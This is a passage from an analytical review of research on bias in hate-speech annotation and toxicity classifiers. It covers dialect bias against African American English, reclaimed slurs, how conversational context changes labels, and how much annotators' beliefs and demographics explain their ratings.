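| Waseem and Hovy | "racism" | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | "sexism" | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | "sexism" | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | "hate speech" | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | "offensive" | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | "harassment" | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | "hateful" | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | "abusive" | 17.8% | 8.0% |

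Waseem and Hovy's "racism" is the only label that a classifier gave to black-aligned tweets less often than to white-aligned ones, and the classifier rarely used it. Most of the racist tweets in its training data were about Muslims. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

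Differences in word choice alone might explain the gap. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the b-word, a sexist insult that people also use casually, appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber therefore compared only tweets that contained the same word. The disparities were generally smaller but tended to persist. For example, among tweets containing the b-word, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets "hateful", against 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

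Their figures for that example can also be read in a less worrying way. With "hateful" and "abusive" combined, the Founta classifier flagged over 99% of the tweets with the b-word in both groups. The same is true of the n-word, and of both words for the Davidson classifier. The classifiers flagged these words whoever used them, and the groups differed only in which toxic label their tweets got.

But the two words can't account for most of the overall gap. Together they appear in at most 4% of the black-aligned tweets, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22% of those tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8% of the white-aligned ones. The rest of the gap must come from other insults or harmless features of the dialect, and the study can't separate their effects.

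### Is it the annotators?

The same correlations could come from the choice of tweets, even if annotators treated AAE fairly. Davidson's team found tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase. If most of the AAE tweets matched a common insult, while many of the white-aligned ones matched "bird", "charlie" or "yankees", annotators who judged every word the same way in every dialect would still label more of the AAE tweets "offensive". Removing one word at a time doesn't rule this out, because the list had about a thousand terms. This is less of a problem for the Founta data, which began with a random sample of tweets, although Founta's team then added negative tweets containing Hatebase terms.

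A classifier might also flag AAE because so many of its AAE training examples are toxic. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested this on the Founta data by building a training set with equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets and the same mix of labels in each. Their classifier still wrongly flagged harmless AAE tweets more often than harmless white-aligned ones. Training it to ignore dialect narrowed the gap, but largely because it then flagged more harmless white-aligned tweets. Balancing the labels doesn't test whether they were correct.

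Sap and colleagues also state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. If people who tweet in AAE insulted each other more often, a higher rate of "offensive" labels would be partly correct. They note that testing the assumption would require a deep understanding of different communities' norms about swearing. Counting swear words wouldn't test it, because people disagree about whether friendly swearing is toxic.

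The best evidence on the annotators comes from an experiment that kept the tweets the same. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and asked crowdworkers whether each one was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw which dialect an AI system thought it was in, and a third group saw the author's likely race. The three groups had 110, 143 and 81 workers, with no overlap, and five people in each group rated each tweet. A "no" counted as 0, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "yes" as 1. The results for the AAE tweets were:

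| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone: mean | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Offensive to you: mean | Offensive to you: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.55 | 42.5% | 0.33 | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 0.44 | 33.1% | 0.30 | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 0.44 | 30.1% | 0.25 | 18.0% |

Telling workers a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race made them less likely to think that the tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race clearly reduced how offensive they found it themselves. In the dialect group, the drop in their own ratings from 0.33 to 0.30 was not statistically significant.

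Since all three groups rated the same tweets, keywords and real differences in toxicity can't explain why their ratings differed. The experiment shows that annotators judge AAE more harshly when they see only the text. Sap and colleagues don't say that they assigned workers to the groups at random, which leaves some room for doubt, though the groups were similar in racial make-up (72% to 77% white). The experiment also doesn't show how much of the 0.42 correlation comes from annotators. The informed workers still gave the AAE tweets an average rating of 0.44.

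The experiment can't rule out that workers chose "no" to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise themselves. A worker who has just read that the author is probably Black may do this whatever their own racial attitudes. This explanation would fit the finding that personal offence fell clearly only when workers were told the author's likely race.

The instructions also complicate the result. Both informed groups read a note explaining that some words, such as the n-word in its "-a" spelling and the suffix "-ass", are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some workers may simply have followed the note, so the drop can't be attributed purely to knowing the dialect. A cleaner test would give everyone the same note and vary only the stated author. The note isn't a problem if the aim is better labels, because guidelines are meant to correct known mistakes, and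 researchers have since tried similar notes on language models.

### Reclaimed slurs

A note about the author helps only if annotators know how it should affect their judgment of the words. That judgment is hardest with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, often as a friendly form of address or an expression of pride.

The obvious solution is to ask members of that group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each annotator judged 100 texts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed: the n-word, the homophobic f-word or the b-word. The texts didn't reveal who had written them, so the annotators answered the main question, whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech, once assuming that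 the author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author didn't.

Agreement was low on every question, by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author doesn't? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The author's group membership clearly changed people's answers. For the f-word and the n-word, annotators were generally less willing to report a text if they thought a member of their own group had written it. But they disagreed about which texts to report even when the author's membership was the same. The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word may partly be an artefact. If nearly everyone would report nearly every outsider who used the word, alpha could be close to zero even though people mostly agreed.

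Some of the disagreement came from knowledge that not everyone in a community shares. One tweet said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense, so they gave opposite labels for the slur's context. In interviews, people also differed on who could reclaim a slur. One trans participant didn't feel entitled to reclaim the f-slur and saw it as belonging more to gay men.

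The study is small, with six to nine people per slur, all connected to AI research. They received no training, and some found it hard to tell the different kinds of reclamation apart, so part of the disagreement may come from the questions. The annotators of the b-word left about 12% of their answers blank, sometimes because the text was about a dog. Still, the low agreement makes it hard to treat any one member's answer as the community's.

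Chance and colleagues also compared the answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. No text with the n-word scored below 0.40. The average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.42 if they assumed the author was Black and 0.14 if they assumed it was anyone else. Perspective's scores were therefore much closer to what would be expected if everyone using the word were an outsider.

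A moderation system could work better with information about the writer, but few platforms ask users for their race or sexuality. Software could infer such traits, as the dialect model does. Chance and colleagues oppose such inference because it would help build surveillance tools.

### Showing annotators the conversation

The preceding comment is much easier to supply than the author's identity, and several teams have measured how much it changes the labels. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. Three workers in each group judged each comment, and the groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine of these became toxic and four became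 harmless.

The effect is small across all 250 comments because nearly all of them were harmless on any reading. Only 20 were labelled toxic by at least one group, and the two groups agreed on just seven of those. Context may not explain all 13 changes, because two groups of three workers would probably have disagreed about a few comments even if they had seen the same thing.

Three larger studies followed, and they disagree about both the size of the effect and its direction.

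| Study | Posts | Labels that changed | Toxic without context | Toxic with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | at least 8.4% | 18% | 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 online comments | 5.3% | higher | lower |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | about 38% | about 25% "hate" | 28% "hate" |

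*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) used reply tweets from the Founta data. Crowdworkers labelled them with the earlier tweets visible, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled them without that context. Context nearly halved the number of tweets labelled abusive, from 1,472 to 800. In one exchange, somebody dreads a work call about an unanswered email and imagines swearing at the person on the other end. The reply, "I'm fucking hanging up now" followed by "\*click\*", is a joke that plays along, though it sounds furious when read alone.

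Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between a swear word in the tweet and the label "abusive" was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they also saw its context. Workers who saw only the tweet were apparently using bad language as a substitute for the missing context, which could plausibly explain what happened with AAE too.

The halving may overstate the effect context would have on a live platform. Many tweets had disappeared by the time Menini and colleagues collected the conversations. They could still retrieve 55% of the tweets that the Founta annotators had considered harmless, but only 38% of the abusive ones. The missing tweets probably included the worst ones, which people would judge abusive in any context.

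Xenos and colleagues, who include most of the Wikipedia team, used comments from the public Civil Comments collection. Ten people had already rated each comment without context, and five new people rated it with the preceding comment. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%, but the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. Some of the smaller shifts would have occurred even if context had no effect, because five raters can't produce every proportion that ten can. The researchers describe the result as consistent with their earlier study, although that study found more toxic comments with context.

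Whether context makes a comment seem more or less toxic probably depends on the kind of conversation. On Twitter, context often shows that swearing is friendly. Wikipedia's editors are more likely to use polite sarcasm, which context shows to be an insult. The design of the Wikipedia study may also have affected its result. In trials, workers who saw many earlier comments tended to ignore them all, so Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed only one and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. The question made workers read the earlier comment, but it may also have made them look harder for toxicity.

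Context matters most for people arguing against hate. One comment in the Xenos data asks someone if they are "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Seven in ten raters called it toxic when they saw it alone. None did after reading the preceding comment, which complained that certain people had ruined the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here.

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) studied such replies on Reddit. Annotators chose between "hate", "counter-hate" (a reply that challenges hate) and "neutral". One group had to read the preceding comment first, with a short delay before the reply appeared, and another group saw only the reply. Of the replies that were counter-hate in context, the second group labelled 26% counter-hate, 55% neutral and 19% hate. A moderation system trained on the second group's labels would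 therefore remove some counter-hate replies.

According to the paper's summary, judgements changed for most comments, but its figures imply about 38%. That is still far more than the roughly 5% in the Wikipedia and Civil Comments studies. Yu and colleagues chose conversations that contained hateful words, and one of their three labels describes how a reply relates to the comment before it, so annotators could hardly assign it without seeing that comment. How often context matters depends on the sample and the labels.

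### Why most datasets still leave it out

*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems still classify comments in isolation, partly because context raises annotation costs by giving annotators more to read, and partly because early classifiers gained little from the extra text. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving their classifiers the preceding comment and found no evidence that any helped. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that simply adding the earlier tweets made Menini and colleagues' classifiers worse.

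Context can still help with the comments whose labels depend on it. If about 95% of labels are the same with or without context, even a classifier that used it perfectly could hardly raise its average score. Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the preceding comment reduced its error when they looked only at comments whose ratings had shifted by at least 20 percentage points. Yu and colleagues, whose data contained many more such cases, found that context significantly improved their classifiers.

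Xenos and colleagues suggest showing annotators the conversation only for comments where it is likely to matter. They trained a model to predict which comments people would rate differently after seeing the previous one, and used it to pick 250 out of about two million. These included clearly more context-sensitive comments than a random 250 did.

### Disagreement with the whole thread in view

Context can improve labels, but annotators who see it may still disagree. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, compared annotation with and without context and reported that context improved quality. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), two annotators saw the ten messages before each Instagram message, but their kappa was only 0.112.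 Their raw agreement was high, but harassment was rare in the data, which lowers kappa.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) looked at why people still disagree when they can see the conversation. Their test set contains just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators read each comment within its thread and first decided whether it might be toxic. Fleiss' kappa for this decision averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments and trained students labelled the rest, but the experts agreed with one another no more than the students did.

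If a comment was toxic, the annotators also described what it implied, for example that a certain group behaves badly or will come to harm. They often gave different answers, so they went back over 47 English comments and sorted each disagreement by its cause:

- **Errors** were slips that an annotator corrected on a second look.
- **Compatible answers** were all correct. One comment discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake and also accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded the harm to Turks and another the criticism of Erdoğan.
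- **Knock-on effects** followed from an earlier answer. Two people who disagree about whom a comment attacks will also describe the attack differently.
- **Differences of perspective** arose when annotators read a comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid. One took an attack on "the GOP" to be about the whole Republican Party, another about Trump's supporters on the far right.
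- **Irreducible disagreements** were those that fitted none of these descriptions, usually because one annotator rejected another's reading.

Excluding knock-on effects, the annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Irreducible disagreements alone made up no more than 9%. An ordinary agreement score would not have distinguished between these kinds of difference.

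For a comment's implication as a whole, a difference on any one question counts, so identical answers, errors and compatible answers covered only 43% of the comments. Differences of perspective accounted for another 36%, and about a fifth involved an irreducible difference. One comment in this last group proposed putting members of Antifa and the Proud Boys, two opposing American political movements, in the same jail cell to "fight it out". The annotators couldn't agree on whether it wished harm on both groups, wished it more on Antifa, or merely expected both to behave badly.

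The annotators were judging their own disagreements, and colleagues may be generous about what counts as a valid reading. Schouten and colleagues also chose the 47 comments, out of 499 in English, because all three annotators agreed that there was a toxic implication. The analysis therefore leaves out disagreements about whether a comment is toxic, which is all that many datasets label.

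## Annotators' beliefs, identity and consistency

Annotators who have read and understood the same thread can still disagree because they hold different views about race, manners or free speech. If such views largely determined the labels, a dataset would mostly reflect who its annotators were. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much labels depend on annotators' beliefs and on characteristics such as race, gender and age.

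### Racist beliefs and toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. They chose the posts so that each had only one feature that might make it seem toxic. Five expressed anti-Black views without swearing, five were in African American English (AAE) with no swearing or prejudice, and five contained swear words but no slurs. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was from 1 to 5, then answered questions about their beliefs. One set of questions, the Modern Racism Scale, asks how strongly people agree, for example, that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights.

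The table shows how participants' scores correlated with their average rating for each type of post. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
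| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

Squaring the correlation between a trait and a rating gives the share of variation in the rating that the trait statistically accounts for. By this measure, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. No trait was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

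Participants' beliefs mattered more than their race. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or in how offensive they found the AAE posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to rate the AAE posts as more offensive.

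A third is probably more than one would find in an ordinary dataset. The researchers made a special effort to recruit conservatives, who are scarce among crowdworkers, and a wider spread of beliefs makes correlations larger. They also asked annotators for personal opinions and gave them no definition to apply. Some of the anti-Black posts also closely resemble statements on the scale. One post reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and one statement is that minorities have recently received more economically than they deserve. Somebody who agrees with the statement is unlikely to call the post racist, so the correlation partly comes from measuring the same opinion twice.

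The second study was closer to ordinary annotation. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts from two existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Some posts now combined swearing or slurs with anti-Black views or AAE. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, with coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21) than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was wider (0.47) for AAE posts containing the n-word spelled with "-a". Annotators' race again made no significant difference to their ratings of AAE.

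These coefficients are much smaller than the first study's correlations, but the two aren't directly comparable. The second study used single ratings instead of averages over five posts, and measured each belief with one question instead of several. Both changes add noise, which usually weakens an association, so the smaller figures don't contradict the larger ones. They are probably a better guide to how much one belief affects one label.

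Sap and colleagues also checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled most. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those below average. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the scores were closer to women's racism ratings than to men's, and slightly closer to white annotators' than to Black annotators', though the racial difference was not significant either (p = 0.07).

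The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimated anti-Black posts much as annotators with racist beliefs did. The evidence for this is weak, because both correlations are low and Perspective scores toxicity, not racism. People with few racist beliefs may also have given nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings. If so, their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with any score, even an accurate one.

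### Stereotypes and sexist attitudes

An annotator's opinion of a group may also affect how readily they see a post as an attack on it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, chosen because the original annotators had disagreed about them.

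Participants rated the competence of groups on a scale of 1 to 8. For each extra point they gave a group, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, or about 23% more over the whole scale. How warm they considered a group made no clear difference. Participants also disagreed with others more often about posts that mentioned groups they considered less competent.

Davani and colleagues then looked at the full Gab dataset, in which 18 trained annotators had labelled 27,665 posts. They had no record of those annotators' stereotypes, so they measured stereotypes in the English language. They used word representations learned from Wikipedia to calculate how close each group's name was to words about competence. The trained annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores, as the untrained participants had. But they labelled more of these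 posts as hate speech by majority vote, the opposite of the first result. The researchers suggest that training may have made the annotators more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users attack those groups more often.

Finally, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels. All three flagged harmless posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped in language as cold or incompetent. The pattern for missed hate speech differed between classifiers.

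Davani and colleagues conclude that annotators' stereotypes affect their labels and, through them, automated moderation. There is direct evidence that stereotypes affect labels, though the effect is small. The effect on moderation is an inference, since none of the three studies tests whether annotators' stereotypes carry over into a classifier. If Gab users often attack a group, a classifier trained on their posts may over-flag posts about that group even when every label is correct, as Perspective's early model did. A direct test would compare two classifiers trained on the same posts, one with labels from people who think highly of a group and the other with labels from people who don't.

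Prejudice can also make annotators label too much as hateful. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) gave 109 American crowdworkers tweets from a set of 140 directed at seven public figures. Experts had labelled 50 of the 140 as misogynistic or other hate speech. Each worker judged 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then sorted 15 others into five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". Afterwards they answered a questionnaire measuring hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women) and benevolent sexism (valuing women for stereotypical virtues and believing they need protection).

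Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism tended to label more of the tweets as hate speech (correlation 0.48) and to agree less often with the experts (−0.47). The correlations for hostile sexism were weaker, at 0.13 and −0.17. People who think women need protection would plausibly see more attacks on them. The political pattern also differed from the one in the ratings of anti-Black posts. In the yes-or-no round, right-leaning workers labelled 42% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 29% for left-leaning workers.

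Agreement with the experts is a poor measure of skill in this study. The experts labelled only 36% of the tweets hateful, so a worker who labelled every tweet harmless would have agreed with them about 64% of the time. In the yes-or-no round, left-leaning workers agreed with the experts 70% of the time, right-leaning workers 63% and centrists 58%. The workers who agreed least may mostly have been those who used the hate speech label too often.

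Carelessness could produce a similar result. In the second round, five of the six options were types of hate speech, so a worker clicking at random would have chosen hate speech 83% of the time. Workers who described themselves as conscientious chose it less often, with a correlation of −0.48. The researchers removed workers who failed either of two attention checks, but some of the apparent effect of benevolent sexism may still come from workers who rushed through both the tweets and the questionnaire.

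### Prejudice or a difference in values?

Some of these differences are disagreements about manners rather than prejudice, which means applying different standards depending on who is speaking or who is under attack. For example, people with traditional values found swearing more offensive, and evidence cannot prove them wrong. A website for children and a forum for football fans might reasonably choose different standards.

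Comparing ratings across types of post can help distinguish prejudice from tolerance of rude language. A tolerant annotator should rate every kind of post as less offensive. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs gave lower ratings only to the anti-Black posts. In the second, they also tended to rate AAE posts as more offensive, although that result was borderline. Prejudice explains this pattern better than tolerance does.

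Support for free speech is harder to classify. People can find a post offensive and still think it should stay up, so a belief in free speech need not affect their ratings. In the second study, supporters of free offensive speech rated AAE posts as more racist, which is unexpected if their principle is tolerance. But they also tended to hold more racist beliefs, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two scales in the first study. Sap and colleagues tested each trait separately, so their results don't show which one was responsible.

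The same problem affects any claim about cause. Conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70, and the apparent effect of either might be due to the other or to something nobody measured, such as age or where people live. Participants also rated the posts before they answered the questions about race, and someone who had just called five anti-Black posts harmless may have adjusted their later answers to match. Experiments can show whether learning an author's dialect changes ratings, because researchers can choose who is told, but researchers can't assign people beliefs.

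Annotators also don't always act on their values. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowdworkers about how they label hate speech. Several said they set a high bar for hate speech because they valued free speech, and one sometimes put personal values before the instructions. But most followed the instructions even when they disagreed with them, largely because the people who post the tasks can refuse to pay and, as one worker said, "are not looking for my opinion".

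### How much disagreement do these traits explain?

To find out how much annotators' traits matter, researchers have to separate them from two other sources of variation. Some people are strict about everything, and some posts strike nearly everyone as offensive. A regression can include a separate term for each:

rating = overall average + annotator's usual strictness + post's usual offensiveness + effects of traits + remainder

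Suppose the average rating is 2.0, an annotator usually rates posts 0.5 above average, and a post is usually rated 1.5 above average. The model then predicts a rating of 4.0 before adding any effect of the annotator's age or race. A trait counts as having an effect only if people who share it differ from everyone else by more than chance differences in individual strictness would produce.

Leaving out a term for the individual annotator can make a regression's estimates of the effects of annotators' traits look much more certain than they are. POPQUORN, a dataset of 1,500 Reddit comments, has 13,036 offensiveness ratings from only 262 annotators, or about 50 each. Without the term, if one woman in her sixties is unusually strict, her 50 ratings count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that women in their sixties are strict. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) ran the same regression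 on this dataset with and without the term. The differences below are in points on a five-point scale, relative to a comparison group for each trait.

| Annotators | Difference without annotator term | p | Difference with annotator term | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 ± 0.04 | under 0.001 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Non-binary | −0.23 ± 0.06 | under 0.001 | −0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 ± 0.04 | under 0.001 | −0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.06 |
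| Aged 60–64 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.19 ± 0.18 | 0.29 |

The estimates hardly changed, but their standard errors (the figures after "±") more than tripled, and none of the differences remained significant. The groups may still rate differently. With the annotator's term included, the data are consistent with Black annotators rating comments anywhere from 0.13 points lower to 0.50 points higher than the comparison group. A dataset with 262 annotators is too small to show whether the groups differ, however many ratings each annotator gives.

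The model in the second study by Sap and colleagues has a term for each annotator but none for each post, so it treats six ratings of one very offensive post as unrelated. Because the raters for each post were chosen to be balanced, this should not bias the results much, though it may affect how certain they look.

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis includes both terms and covers four datasets: POPQUORN, Measuring Hate Speech, D3CODE (which has annotators from several countries) and Kumar and others' collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They considered up to 19 annotator characteristics and over 300 features of the text, such as the number of slurs and the length of the words, and also tested interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. With so many candidates, some would look important by chance. They therefore used a method that shrinks small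 and uncertain effects towards zero, and counted only the effects that remained clearly different from zero.

No annotator characteristic had a surviving effect of its own in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. Five of the seven surviving effects in POPQUORN were effects of text features, such as the number of hateful or negative words, as were 11 of the 15 in Measuring Hate Speech.

Age and politics still mattered in combination with other factors. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The conservative and liberal patterns largely cancel out when ratings are averaged over all annotators, so age seems to make no difference.

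The other two datasets gave different results. The researchers split D3CODE's 4,309 annotators into random halves, which they analysed separately. How much an annotator cares about protecting vulnerable people from harm had an effect of its own in both halves. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both, even though the annotators had similar backgrounds and had rated the same posts. In three samples from the Kumar data, the only characteristics that survived every time were an annotator's opinions about the particular comment, namely whether they were fine with seeing it and whether they thought a site should remove it.

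Maurer and colleagues take this to suggest that attitudes to specific posts may explain more than broad demographics do. That is probably true, but asking whether a site should remove a comment is close to asking for the toxicity label again. The answer predicts the label well but doesn't explain why one person wants the comment removed and another doesn't.

The method is also deliberately strict, as the researchers acknowledge. It could easily miss a small but real effect of race or gender, especially in the Kumar data, where each model used only a small part of the dataset. The evidence against large, general effects of demographics is therefore stronger than the evidence that there are no effects at all.

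### Gender, race and polarisation

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that race and gender consistently explain why annotators split into opposing camps. They analysed the Kumar data, the ratings from Sap and colleagues' 571-post study, and the two DICES datasets, in which people judged conversations with chatbots.

Their measure of polarisation looks for a second peak in the ratings. It starts at the most common rating and moves outwards in both directions. If the number of votes only falls, the score is 0. If it rises again, there may be a second camp:

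polarisation = largest rise away from the main peak / height of the main peak

Suppose five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. The main peak is three votes at 1, and the count later rises from zero votes at 4 to two at 5. Polarisation is that rise divided by the peak, which is 2/3, or 0.67. Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 score 0 because the annotators differ a little but don't form two camps.

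To see whether gender explains a split, the researchers recalculate the polarisation score for women and men separately. In one of their simulated examples, a comment has a polarisation of 0.62 overall, but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Much of the split disappears within each gender, so gender explains part of it. They then compare this result with the results for random groups of the same sizes, since some random groups will also have low polarisation by chance.

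Five annotators per post, as in most of the Kumar data, are too few to score polarisation reliably within groups. A group needs at least three ratings to get a score, so if three women and two men rate a comment, there is no score for the men. Scattered votes can also leave every group polarised. For example, ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5 have a polarisation of 1, and every group of three or more of these annotators scores at least 0.5. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many such comments in the Kumar and Sap data, and call this "inherent" polarisation because no grouping of the available annotators removes it. With so few votes, it may partly depend on which points on the rating scale received no votes by chance.

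The researchers calculate scores for each comment and then average them. Pooling the votes on different comments can hide differences between groups, because women may find one comment more toxic than men do and another less toxic, and the two differences cancel out. The researchers estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for a fairly reliable result and that more add little, though only the DICES datasets have enough annotators to test this well.

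The paper's figures are less consistent than its conclusion. Race was significant in three of the four datasets and gender in two. Most of the significant effects were below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the Kumar data, is based on only 31 data points. The paper's formula also gives the opposite sign to the explanation in its text, so the sign of a single value can't be safely interpreted. Whichever sign is right, the effect for Black annotators reverses between the two DICES datasets, which means they were more united than random groups of annotators in one dataset and more divided in the other.

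Both analyses can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose all women rate one comment 5 and another 1, while all men do the reverse. Women and men have the same average of 3, so gender has no effect of its own in a regression, but it fully explains the split on each comment. Maurer and colleagues would find such a pattern only as an interaction between gender and some feature of the text, and they found a few such interactions. In D3CODE, for example, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts with insults related to prostitution. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also left out comments with no polarisation, so they looked for group differences in the comments where such differences were most likely to appear.

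A less reassuring explanation is that the polarisation method does not account for individual annotators. In the DICES datasets, the same people judged many conversations. If a few Black annotators happen to have similar tastes, they will tend to agree across many conversations, while the random groups they are compared with are redrawn for each one. Some of the significant results may therefore come from particular people and not from the group, as with the Black, non-binary and older annotators in POPQUORN.

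### Predicting one person's labels

Researchers can test whether knowing an annotator's group helps to predict their labels. It may not, even if groups differ on average. White annotators may be more likely on average than Black annotators to call AAE toxic, but this may not be true of a particular white annotator. Treating an average as if it described every member of a group is called the ecological fallacy.

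Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the Kumar data. They started with a language model that learned to predict each annotator's labels separately, then added a component shared by annotators in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also built a version that shuffled annotators between groups at random.

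The real groups brought no significant improvement. For women's labels, the average macro F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men's labels, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. But the model already had about 20 labels from each annotator. If a woman's labels show that she is strict about sexist insults, giving the model her gender as well may add little, even if her gender partly explains her strictness.

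Predicting the labels of new annotators is a better test, because the model has none of their labels to learn from. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 on five tasks, including rating the offensiveness of the POPQUORN comments. Some versions received only the text, others also received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others received the text with an identification number for each annotator.

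When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions somewhat. An identification number for each person improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number made no real difference. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

The two results seem inconsistent, since demographics that help with familiar annotators ought to help a little with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns her habits rather than those of her group.

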